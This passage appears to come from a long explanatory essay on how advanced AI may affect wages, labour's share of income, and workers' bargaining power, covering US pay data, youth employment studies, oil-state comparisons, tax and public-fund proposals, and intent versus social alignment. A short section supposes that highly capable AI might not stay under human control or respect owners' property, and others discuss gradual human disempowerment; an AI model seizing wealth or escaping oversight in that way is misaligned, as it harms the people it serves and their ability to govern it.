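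These losses are modest for such enormous changes, but the share might not stay at 5 per cent. If growth makes energy or land hard to do without, their owners will receive more. Trammell and Patel think the share may stay low for a long time, but they expect it to approach 100 per cent eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

Albrecht argues that capital might not grow without limit because land is scarce. But slower growth in machines would not necessarily help workers, because landowners could get much of the income that machine owners did not. Restrepo's partial reply is that AI can also help expand the supply of land and energy. He also shows that wages and rents combined would still rise even if it did not, but that would not help a tenant whose wages fell while their rent went up.

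Among people who accept that machines could do almost any job, the dispute about the level of pay is largely about equipment, land and energy. Pay can hold up if these inputs remain cheap enough for people to use. It falls if demand from machines raises the price of these inputs faster than technology makes people more productive.

### Will people still own the machines?

All of these models assume that people own the capital and that the law protects what they own. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel rely on this without saying so. They also assume that people will stay in control of AI and invest sensibly in a world of minds much more capable than their own. Mowshowitz accepts that inequality would grow as they predict if all this held, but he doesn't think such a world would last.

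He quotes the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who mocks two comforting beliefs. The first is that one's labour will always be valuable. People who give up this belief adopt the second, that their shares in AI companies will always be valuable because private property will remain sacred and human. Ben Thompson similarly finds it odd to imagine AI with such extraordinary abilities still governed by the property law of 2025.

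Intent alignment would remove part of this worry, since an aligned AI would not try to take its operator's wealth against the operator's wishes, but it would not guarantee that people in general kept theirs. Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts and foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income. For example, a founder could leave a fortune to an AI-run foundation with instructions to advance science and reinvest all its earnings. The AI could follow those instructions faithfully for centuries without any of the profits reaching a living person.

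We cannot tell from the objection which way wages would move. If property rights weakened, voters might take some of the wealth from AI owners and share it out, as Mowshowitz expects if democratic control survives, or a small group might take everyone else's savings. Either outcome would affect living standards far more than a similar change would have in Victorian Britain, where mill owners still needed workers and had to pay them something. People whose work had lost most of its value would have to live on what they owned or what others gave them.

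## What has happened to pay and jobs since AI came into wide use?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, average real pay in the United States has risen about half as fast as output per hour. Labour's share of output has fallen to its lowest level on record. Some young workers have clearly done worse than others. It is much harder to say how much of this is due to AI, because the labour share was already falling 20 years earlier.

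### Pay and output in the United States

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.0 per cent of the value of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The table shows how fast output and pay have grown. Pay here includes benefits and is adjusted for consumer prices, so it is a consumption wage.

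| | Output per hour | Real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +2.0% | +0.1% |
| 2024 | +3.2% | +2.2% |
| 2025 | +2.3% | +1.4% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | +2.1% | +1.0% |

Between 2022 and 2025, output per hour rose by about 7.7 per cent and real pay by about 3.7 per cent. Workers on average therefore did not become poorer, but their pay fell relative to output. The typical worker's pay may have risen by less, since large rises for a few highly paid people pull up the average.

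US output per hour has risen by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous 12 years but the same as the average since 1947, so the growth is fairly ordinary by historical standards, although Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) describes the period as a productivity boom. Some of the growth may also be a rebound. According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-advertising site, a surge in hiring around 2022 lowered output per hour, and recent growth has been reversing that slump.

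A broader measure gives an even lower labour share. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The share is on track to be below half for 2026 as a whole, which would make it the first such year since records began in 1929. This measure counts only employees' pay, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their work.

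Both measures include the cost of replacing worn-out equipment in capital's share. AI hardware loses value quickly, so some of the income that no longer goes to workers may pay for new chips instead of making owners richer.

### How much of the fall came before AI?

Labour's share was 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Other figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics make it possible to estimate when it fell. Labour's share equals unit labour cost, which is what a business pays its workers for each unit of output, divided by the price of that unit. The table starts from the 52.8 per cent that the bureau reported for spring 2026 in the September edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and works backwards using that edition's indexes.

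| | Unit labour costs | Output prices | Estimated labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 100 | 100 | 56.4% |
| Early 2024 | 119.6 | 123.5 | 54.6% |
| Spring 2025 | 122.4 | 126.5 | 54.6% |
| Spring 2026 | 124.0 | 132.5 | 52.8% |

These estimates are rough because the indexes include farms, the figure for 2000 comes from an older version of the data, and the bureau revised its recent figures again in November. Even so, about seven and a half points of the 11-point fall since 2000 came before 2017. Generative AI cannot have caused that part, and could have caused at most some of the remaining three and a half.

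The labour share hardly changed between early 2024 and spring 2025, then dropped by almost two percentage points in a year. Over that year, output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent and hourly pay by 3.5 per cent, but the prices businesses charged rose by 4.7 per cent. The product wage, which is hourly pay adjusted for those prices, therefore fell by about 1 per cent while productivity rose.

Consumer prices rose especially fast in the second quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of about 6 per cent, judging by the bureau's figures for pay before and after inflation. Real wage growth turned negative that quarter for the first time since 2022, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Many employers review pay only once a year, so pay tends to lag when prices jump. Lower costs from AI could explain higher profits, but they would not normally make prices rise faster. Inflation slowed sharply in the third quarter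 and real pay grew again, so workers may recover some of the lost share.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, said in a speech in November that labour's share of national income stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War, began to fall in 2001, and fell faster after the pandemic (as reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Part of the fall comes from how the share is measured. For example, if the owner of a small firm takes more profit and less salary, labour's share falls although nobody's work or income has changed.

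Barr said a downward trend remains after adjusting for such changes, and that research suggests three causes. Technology may have reduced demand for workers, a few large companies may dominate more industries, and workers may have less bargaining power. All three could have contributed since 2001, and AI could strengthen any of them.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The national figures cannot separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that happened after 2022. A better approach is to compare workers in jobs where AI can do much of the work with workers in jobs where it can't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does this using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. The August 2026 version covers millions of American workers up to June 2026.

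Researchers found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025.

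The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers in exposed jobs were dismissed. If employment in less exposed jobs had grown by 10 per cent, for example, a gap of 19 per cent would mean that employment in exposed jobs had fallen by about 11 per cent (1.10 × 0.81 ≈ 0.89). Employment could fall that much without any dismissals if employers hired fewer graduates. The figures also don't show how many of the people who would otherwise have held these jobs found other work, or what that work paid.

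The national job market can be healthy despite a gap this large. If young people in exposed occupations are one in 50 workers, a 19 per cent shortfall is less than 0.4 per cent of all jobs. In the 2025 version of the study, the change appeared more in employment than in pay. Such a change is easy to miss in wage statistics, which leave out graduates who are never hired.

This is the pattern one would expect if AI were taking over junior tasks first. In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, the harm comes later, as a shortage of senior workers. It is too early to see such a shortage in the data, because the people affected have been in the job market for only a few years.

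### Interest rates and earlier over-hiring

Two other common explanations for the gap are higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 per cent by the middle of 2023. Higher rates make investors less willing to wait for profits, which particularly hurts technology firms, and those firms employ many people in exposed occupations. Many had also hired heavily during the pandemic and ended up with more staff than they needed. A firm with too many staff often stops recruiting before it dismisses anyone, so new graduates suffer most.

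ChatGPT appeared in the middle of these changes, so we can't tell from the timing of the first decline which was responsible. The 2025 version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing workers within the same firm. This comparison removes the effect of high interest rates if they make a firm cut all its recruitment equally, but not if the firm cuts junior programmers more than junior sales staff for reasons unrelated to AI.

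Later data make interest rates and over-hiring less convincing as the main cause. The Federal Reserve stopped raising rates in July 2023 and cut them in late 2024 and again in 2025. Firms that over-hired in 2021 should also have corrected the mistake by now. Yet the gap kept widening until at least mid-2026, while AI was becoming more capable. Interest rates and over-hiring probably contributed to the early decline, but AI better explains why it continued.

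A general slowdown in hiring can also hurt young people more than others, because they are more often looking for a first job. In a February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), Barr said the job market had slowed through the previous summer and was now stabilising. But a general slowdown alone would not explain why young people in exposed occupations did worse than others of the same age.

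### Studies that found little effect

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024, linked the answers to official records, and compared workers and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with those that had not. Their estimates ruled out average effects on earnings or recorded hours of more than 1 per cent in either direction.

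One reason is that the chatbots saved little time, about 3 per cent of working hours by users' own reports. Only 3 to 7 per cent of the estimated productivity gain reached their pay, so a worker who became 3 per cent more productive would have received a rise of at most about 0.2 per cent. This is some of the most direct evidence on who receives the gains from AI. It is less clear whether employers received the rest, since some workers may have used the time they saved to take longer breaks or do more careful work.

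The Danish and American results are more compatible than they seem. People who already have jobs may keep their pay and hours even if their employer recruits fewer graduates. The Danish data also stop in 2024, when most people used AI for short tasks, and more recent systems can do much longer tasks by themselves. The study is therefore good evidence that the first wave of chatbots changed little for their users, but weak evidence about the effects of AI in 2026.

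The Budget Lab at Yale University looked for a wider disruption in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). It compared how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States had changed since ChatGPT appeared with how quickly it changed in the early years of office computers and the internet. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in those periods, and the change had begun before ChatGPT appeared.

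This method would detect large numbers of people changing occupations, but not a fall in pay within an occupation. If every translator's rates halved but all of them kept translating, the mix of occupations would stay the same.

More recent figures for the whole job market are also fairly reassuring. According to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), American employers had 7.5 million vacancies in September 2026 and dismissed or laid off 1.6 million people, little changed from the month before. Another 3.4 million people quit, which fewer would do if they expected trouble finding another job. However, total hours worked grew by only 0.2 per cent over the year to the third quarter, while output grew by 2.3 per cent. Producing more with almost no extra labour does not harm people who have jobs, but it makes it harder for newcomers to find one.

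### Call centres

Call centres are among the clearest cases of falling employment. Revelio Labs, a workforce analytics firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres for other work went into other customer service, sales or office jobs. Like displaced weavers, they had work but usually earned less than before, and many of their new jobs are also exposed to AI. But the decline is still small, and about 19 out of 20 call centre jobs remain. Its timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but the global total does not show what would have happened without AI.

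### Programmers write more code than customers use

Higher productivity in one task may do little for profits or pay, and software shows why. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

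If a team writes 2.8 times as much code but releases only 1.3 times as much software, it writes more than twice as much code per release as before. The extra code may make the products better, but much of it may also be waiting for somebody to test it, approve it or decide whether customers want it. Faster coding does not remove these bottlenecks.

The results are a reason for caution about claims that employers are keeping all the gains from AI. A programmer who produces 180 per cent more code may not produce nearly that much more value, so a small pay rise may reflect a small gain in value. As AI learns to test and release software too, the bottlenecks could ease. Each programmer's work might then become more valuable, or firms might need fewer programmers.

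### Building data centres

So far, much of AI's effect on the American economy has come from building it rather than using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The effect is small because most of the money goes on imported equipment. He put the total at about 0.6 per cent after including the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rose. Furman called the evidence of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

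The latest official figures fit that account. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent. Faster growth in investment was one of the two main reasons growth picked up, and imports also rose more than in the previous quarter.

If Furman is right, AI has not yet raised output per hour enough to explain a large gap between pay and productivity. It could still have reduced labour's share through so-so automation, which takes over work without saving much money. But enough automation to do that would probably have put more people out of work than the payroll data suggest.

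### Would an Engels' pause be visible yet?

The American figures partly match Allen's account of Britain, in which profits and investment rose while real pay stood still for 30 years. Investment is booming, and profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Unlike in Allen's account, pay is also growing, though more slowly than output.

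A few years of slow pay growth could easily be chance. Suppose that the gap between productivity growth and real pay growth varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year because of oil prices, recessions and other events unrelated to AI. A common rule is to take a gap seriously only when its average is at least twice its standard error, the amount by which chance would typically shift that average. If the years are independent of each other, the number of years needed is:

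*n* = (2 × 1.5 ÷ *g*)²

Here *g* is the average gap in percentage points a year.

| Average gap | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0.63 points, as in Allen's figures for 1800–1830 | 23 |
| 1.0 point | 9 |
| 1.3 points, as in the United States from 2022 to 2025 | 6 |

On these assumptions, a gap as large as the recent American one would not stand out clearly until about the end of 2028. A pause as slow as the one Allen describes would not stand out until the mid-2040s. The figure of 1.5 points is only a rough guess, and halving it would cut the wait to a quarter.

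It would take even longer to show that AI was responsible. Labour's share was already falling by about 0.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2017. If AI doubled that rate, the extra fall would take about 19 years to detect in national averages. Comparisons between more and less exposed workers, like the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, can find an effect much sooner, but they cannot show what is happening to average pay.

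Revisions to the labour share add to the uncertainty. Indeed Hiring Lab used preliminary data to report a share of 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, but by June the official estimate was 53.7. In September, the estimate for the second quarter was 52.8 per cent. The bureau must since have raised it to at least 53.0, because in November it called 53.0 the lowest level ever. A change of a few tenths of a point in one quarter therefore means very little.

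The average American worker has not become poorer since 2022, and AI has not caused mass unemployment. However, the data do not rule out a long period in which pay grows more slowly than output. If pay and output per hour kept growing at their 2022–2025 rates for 20 years, and consumer and output prices rose at the same rate, real pay would rise by about 28 per cent but labour's share would fall from 53 to about 41 per cent.

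## Could workers still win a share of the gains?

Even if labour's share of income keeps falling, workers could still claim part of what goes to owners. British workers in the nineteenth century had some bargaining power because employers needed their labour, strikes stopped production, and governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers and feared they would rebel. AI that does what its operators want could weaken all these sources of power.

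### Strikes, taxes and soldiers

Strikes put little pressure on employers if AI systems can carry on the work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect unions to lose leverage for this reason. Individual workers would lose leverage too, which may matter more. British wages rose for about 30 years before most workers had the vote or secure unions, probably because growing industries competed to hire them. If firms can use AI to grow without hiring, they won't need to compete for workers.

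Governments depend on their citizens' work for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence, together with the need for recruits, pushed states to become more responsive. States that wanted productive taxpayers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. If a state got most of its money from AI companies, it would lose less by neglecting its citizens.

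Governments also need police officers and soldiers to enforce their orders, and these people can refuse. They come from the population they control, so a government that treats that population badly enough risks mutiny. An intent-aligned system flying an army's drones would try to do what its commanders wanted, so better intent alignment would weaken this protection. AI surveillance could also help a government stop protests before they grew. Refusal was never a reliable protection, as troops showed when they attacked the Manchester reform meeting in 1819. But if Acemoglu and Robinson are right that fear of revolt won British workers the vote, workers would be in a much weaker position if governments no longer feared revolt.

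Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, borrow a much older example of weapons changing who holds power. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could carry weapons made of it. When iron later armed whole armies of foot soldiers, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Armed machines could reverse that change if a few people controlled them.

### The comparison with oil states

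Drago and Laine's main comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. One explanation is that a ruler with oil gains little from good schools or courts, because the oil brings in money regardless of what the population can do. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentive to stop investing in people. They think the incentive will be stronger with AI, because oil runs out and producing it still takes some workers.

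*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. It reports that corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in 2022 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By comparison, oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Most rich countries therefore still depend heavily on taxing people.

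Oil states also differ greatly from one another. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by one autocrat for decades, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear for their power, and that Oman's rulers faced a credible threat of revolt. AI surveillance could remove that kind of threat, so the example is only partly reassuring.

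Norway shared its oil wealth without any such threat. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and its national investment fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Drago and Laine think few countries could copy Norway. However, established democracies would be in much the same position when AI arrives as Norway was when it found oil, so the comparison is more alarming for people living under autocrats.

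### What workers have now that they lacked in 1820

Most British workers in 1820 had no vote, no legal right to combine over pay, and little to fall back on except parish relief. Workers in rich democracies now have the vote, legal unions and large welfare states. They have to defend and use these rights, which is easier than winning them from nothing. Their votes also count the same whether or not employers need their labour.

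*Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts may underrate this possibility. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that they all assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Voters whose incomes were falling might well interrupt that progress by taxing AI or restricting its use.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power can become political power, as when tobacco companies spent decades influencing laws and public opinion. They also think that if a government taxes AI companies and pays the money to citizens, the citizens come to need the government more than it needs them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. For established democracies, that seems more reasonable than treating collapse as the default.

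The argument does give workers a reason to act early and to favor measures that start sooner and are harder to reverse. A promise to share the gains from AI once employers no longer need workers would be easy to break, like the promises of poor relief in Acemoglu and Robinson's account.

### How high would taxes have to be?

Suppose that labour's share of income falls, and the government taxes capital income to make up the lost pay. Let *s* be labour's original share, *n* its new share, and *G* the new level of output divided by the old one. The extra tax rate on capital income is then:

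tax rate = (*s* − *n* × *G*) ÷ ((1 − *n*) × *G*)

The table starts from a labour share of 60 per cent. Its top line shows the pay households have lost, and its bottom line shows the capital income available to tax.

| Labour's share falls to | Output unchanged | Output up 25% | Output up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 33% | 13% | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 35% | 25% |

These rates only keep workers' household incomes level. For incomes to grow as fast as output, the government would need the rates in the "output unchanged" column, however fast the economy grew. For example, if the American labour share fell from 53 to 41 per cent over 20 years while pay kept growing at its recent rate, the government could keep incomes level with no extra tax. It would need an extra tax of about 20 per cent to keep them growing as fast as output.

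Existing taxes change the calculation a little. Suppose the government taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent. Labour's share then falls from 60 to 40 per cent while output stays the same. To maintain both household incomes and public services, the government would have to raise the tax on capital income from 20 to 47 per cent.

These rates are high but not absurd, and growth lowers them quickly. But the calculation is optimistic in other ways. Some capital income only pays for replacing worn-out equipment, which matters a good deal for AI hardware. If a quarter of it is spent this way, the 33 per cent tax in the table takes 44 per cent of what owners have left after replacing equipment. The calculation also assumes the tax does not reduce investment or drive it abroad. Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital, but governments competing for data centres have a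 strong reason to undercut one another.

### Taxing profits, tokens and computing power

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide an owner's income into two parts. The normal return is the minimum an investor needs to invest, and rent is anything above that. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but taxing rent does not, because the investment is still worth making. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. A huge profit at an AI company might come from a lack of competition or be the reward for an investment that could easily have failed.

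Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption as wages shrink. A permanent 25 per cent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth, since people pay it wherever their money came from. If the government returned the revenue as an equal payment to everyone, rich households would pay more than they got back.

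A consumption tax misses profits that owners never spend. If AI systems eventually reinvested most of what they produced, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4 per cent of the capital a year, which balances people's consumption now against their consumption later. It depends on how patient people are, not on what the AI systems are trying to achieve.

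A more immediate proposal is to tax tokens, the small units of text by which companies measure AI use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, recommend a surcharge at the point of sale. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill in August 2026 that would tax tokens to protect workers from mass unemployment, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Casar argues that a token tax works even if employers dismiss workers before AI companies make a profit. He would also tax computing power, so that companies could not avoid the tax by changing how they count tokens.

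Jackson and Kanik's model supports Casar on timing. If one company controls AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than replaceable workers' losses, so a tax on profits cannot cover them. If AI companies compete, the government can tax the engineers who build AI, whose pay rises fastest. In the earlier example with three equal groups of workers, the model's equations imply that the tax needed to restore replaceable workers' old pay would peak at about 27 per cent of engineers' pay. It could fall to 11 per cent once output was 50 per cent higher than before AI, and to zero once output had doubled. Sharing the gains equally would take a tax that stayed at 33 per cent.

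Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses from a token tax, because taxing what firms use in production makes the economy less efficient. But the exemption would cover the firms that replace workers with AI, so it makes sense only if the tax is meant to raise money and not to slow automation as well.

### Giving people a share of AI companies

In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no stocks, according to Trammell and Patel. A government could own shares on everyone's behalf. Korinek and Lockwood see this as a kind of insurance, since the shares pay most if workers lose a large part of their income to AI and little if AI falls short of expectations.

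Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the boldest version in June 2026, a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would pay dividends and provide money for housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). In September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed a milder scheme, an "AI Horizon Fund" that would use taxes on technology profits to address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026).

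Half of even a very large industry would provide only a small income to each of 340 million people. If the companies were worth $4 trillion, the fund would hold $2 trillion, and a 4 per cent annual payout would give each American about $235 a year. To match Norway's fund per person, it would need more than $100 trillion. The payments would become important only if AI companies came to earn a large part of national income, which is when people would need them most. The fund's main weakness is that investors who have lost half their shares may expect to lose more, and so invest less.

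Another approach is to give people shares in their own names. The American government has already created investment accounts for children, with an initial deposit at birth. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Economic Policy Framework* that these accounts eventually cover all working-age adults, starting with young people entering work and workers in occupations exposed to AI. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies. A future government would probably find it harder to take back people's own accounts than to cut a benefit. But the accounts grow slowly. At 7 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 after 18 years, which is useful for retraining but far too little to replace a lost salary. Anthropic accepts that the accounts cannot make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

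### Basic income and wage insurance

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. If each adult receives a quarter of average income per adult, the payments cost a quarter of national income. When capital receives 60 per cent of national income, funding the scheme through a tax on capital income would take about 42 per cent of that income. Cancelling benefits that the payment replaced would reduce the cost. A payment of this size would be too small to replace most salaries.

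Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Fortune (2026) reported that he would fund it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. Some people would prefer to pay only those who work. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, who found that a work requirement makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social contact, a structure to the day or greater political stability.

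Wage insurance is a much smaller measure for people who lose one job and take another at lower pay. For example, if a worker's salary fell from $60,000 to $40,000, the government might cover half the difference for two years. This would partly replace the loan that displaced workers cannot get in Beraja and Zorzi's model. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance gets people back to work soon enough for lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts to cover its cost, but says that studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. Wage insurance also does nothing for graduates who cannot find a first job, and little for anyone if there are few jobs available.

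Several proposed policies would start or expand only when unemployment rises. Senator Ron Wyden's bill of October 2026 would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Anthropic's framework also uses unemployment as its main trigger, with one set of policies at about 5 per cent, another at about 10 per cent, and a third above historical peaks.

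A trigger based on unemployment could miss a repeat of Engels' pause, because unemployment can stay low while wages stagnate. Anthropic recognises this and says governments should also watch wages and labour's share of income. It does not say how far either would have to fall before stronger measures began.

### Bargaining over how firms use AI

Workers could also negotiate over AI directly. In 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, the Writers Guild of America won an agreement that Hollywood studios could not require writers to use AI. The studios still needed writers, however, and a union whose members AI could fully replace would have much less bargaining power. Workers who want to negotiate would therefore also do better to act early.

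OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, proposes giving workers formal input into how employers use AI. It also proposes "efficiency dividends", which would turn productivity gains into higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours. If AI let a team do five days' work in four, for example, the team might get a four-day week at the same pay. OpenAI called its ideas exploratory and did not say what would make an employer agree to them. An employer that can keep the whole gain has little reason to share it unless a union or the law can make it do so.

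Competition limits what one firm can offer its workers, because a firm that keeps staff its rivals have replaced may lose customers to those rivals. Agreements or laws that cover a whole industry avoid this problem among domestic firms, but they don't remove competition from abroad. Anthropic says that at around 10 per cent unemployment it would support government rules to slow displacement, provided that they applied to every firm. This is a significant concession from an AI company, but the support would come only after many people had lost their jobs.

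### Steering research towards tools that help workers

All of these measures share out income after AI has changed wages. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz would also try to influence which technologies companies develop. Their argument, as Korinek and Lockwood explain it, is that a company developing a robot ignores the resulting fall in other people's wages, an effect economists call a pecuniary externality. If the government could compensate those people at no cost, it should let the company build the most productive machine and share the gains. But redistribution is costly, so a somewhat less productive technology that raises wages can be better overall. A tax on robots, or a subsidy for tools that make workers more productive, would encourage companies to develop such technology.

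Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo found in 2020 that the American tax system favours automation because it taxes labour much more heavily than equipment and software. A firm can therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine that is no cheaper before tax, a particularly bad form of so-so automation. Making the two tax rates more equal would reduce this incentive without requiring officials to decide which inventions were good for workers.

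Subsidies do require that decision, which can be very difficult. A tool that helps translators work faster raises their pay if customers want much more translation, and may lower it if they don't. The same tool can also assist translators at first and then replace them when its developer improves it. Anthropic suggests tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles when they adopt AI, but warns that such credits can attract fraud and keep unproductive firms in business.

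According to Korinek and Stiglitz, steering also stops working once labour has lost most of its value, because no tool can then do much to raise wages. Research could still help people by making the things they buy cheaper, as American grain made food cheaper for British families after 1870.

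## What do definitions of alignment leave out?

Taxes, public funds and union agreements would change who gains from AI systems that already serve their owners. Another approach is to change what the systems aim for, so that an AI would count as aligned only if it took account of the people whose work it replaced. Intent alignment doesn't require this, because it means only that the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. Broader definitions differ on whose wishes matter, and most don't explain what to do when those wishes conflict.

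### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) complain that people who discuss alignment often speak of "our goals" without saying whose goals they mean. In their terms, an AI system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

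Whether a side effect counts as a failure of direct alignment can depend entirely on the operator's attitude. In one of the paper's examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network, with the sole goal of keeping people engaged. It succeeds, but it also makes politics more polarised. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system left out something he cared about. If he finds out and carries on, the system has direct alignment but not social alignment. Similarly, if software lowers a firm's wages, that is a failure of direct alignment only if the owner wanted to protect his staff's pay.

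Korinek and Balwit count lost wages as a pecuniary externality. Social alignment requires weighing this loss but does not forbid causing it. They think a system that creates a lot of value may well be worth using even if it displaces some jobs.

### One factory, several verdicts

Suppose a factory has 100 workers who earn 10 each and an owner who earns 200. The owner asks an AI system to raise his profits, and it plans and runs an automated production line. The workers now earn 8 each and the owner earns 600, while the prices they all pay stay the same. Of the owner's extra 400, 200 comes from the workers' lost wages and 200 from new output.

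The system is intent-aligned because it tried to do what the owner wanted. It also succeeded, and he is satisfied. To judge the result for everyone, economists use a social welfare function, which scores each possible outcome. The table compares three such functions and adds a case in which the owner repays the workers the 200 they lost.

| | Before | After automation | After, if the owner repays 200 |
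|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Sum of the logarithms of incomes | 235.6 | 214.3 | 236.2 |
| Lowest income | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Automation raises total income, but that total doesn't depend on who receives the money. An AI that maximised total income would therefore have no reason to suggest compensating the workers.

Adding up the logarithms of incomes gives equal weight to equal percentage changes, which reflects the view that an extra 10 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Each worker's loss of a fifth of their income then lowers the total by 0.22, and the owner's tripled income raises it by 1.10, so the losses of five workers outweigh his gain. With 100 workers, his income would have to rise from 200 to about a trillion before the total went up.

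A rule based only on how the worst-off person fares, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, also rejects the change. It would have done so even if 99 of the workers had doubled their pay and one had slipped from 10 to 9.

Automation is acceptable by all three measures if the owner makes up the workers' lost pay. Their pay returns to 10, and he still has 400, twice what he started with. But neither the market nor the AI's instructions require him to do this. The workers could offer him nothing in return, because their work is no longer worth 10 to him.

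Korinek and Balwit point out that welfare functions may appeal to programmers because programmers already train many AI systems to maximise a score. They warn that a bad welfare function does harm even when the people who chose it meant well. It can also leave out things that people care about besides outcomes, such as whether the owner broke a promise to his staff.

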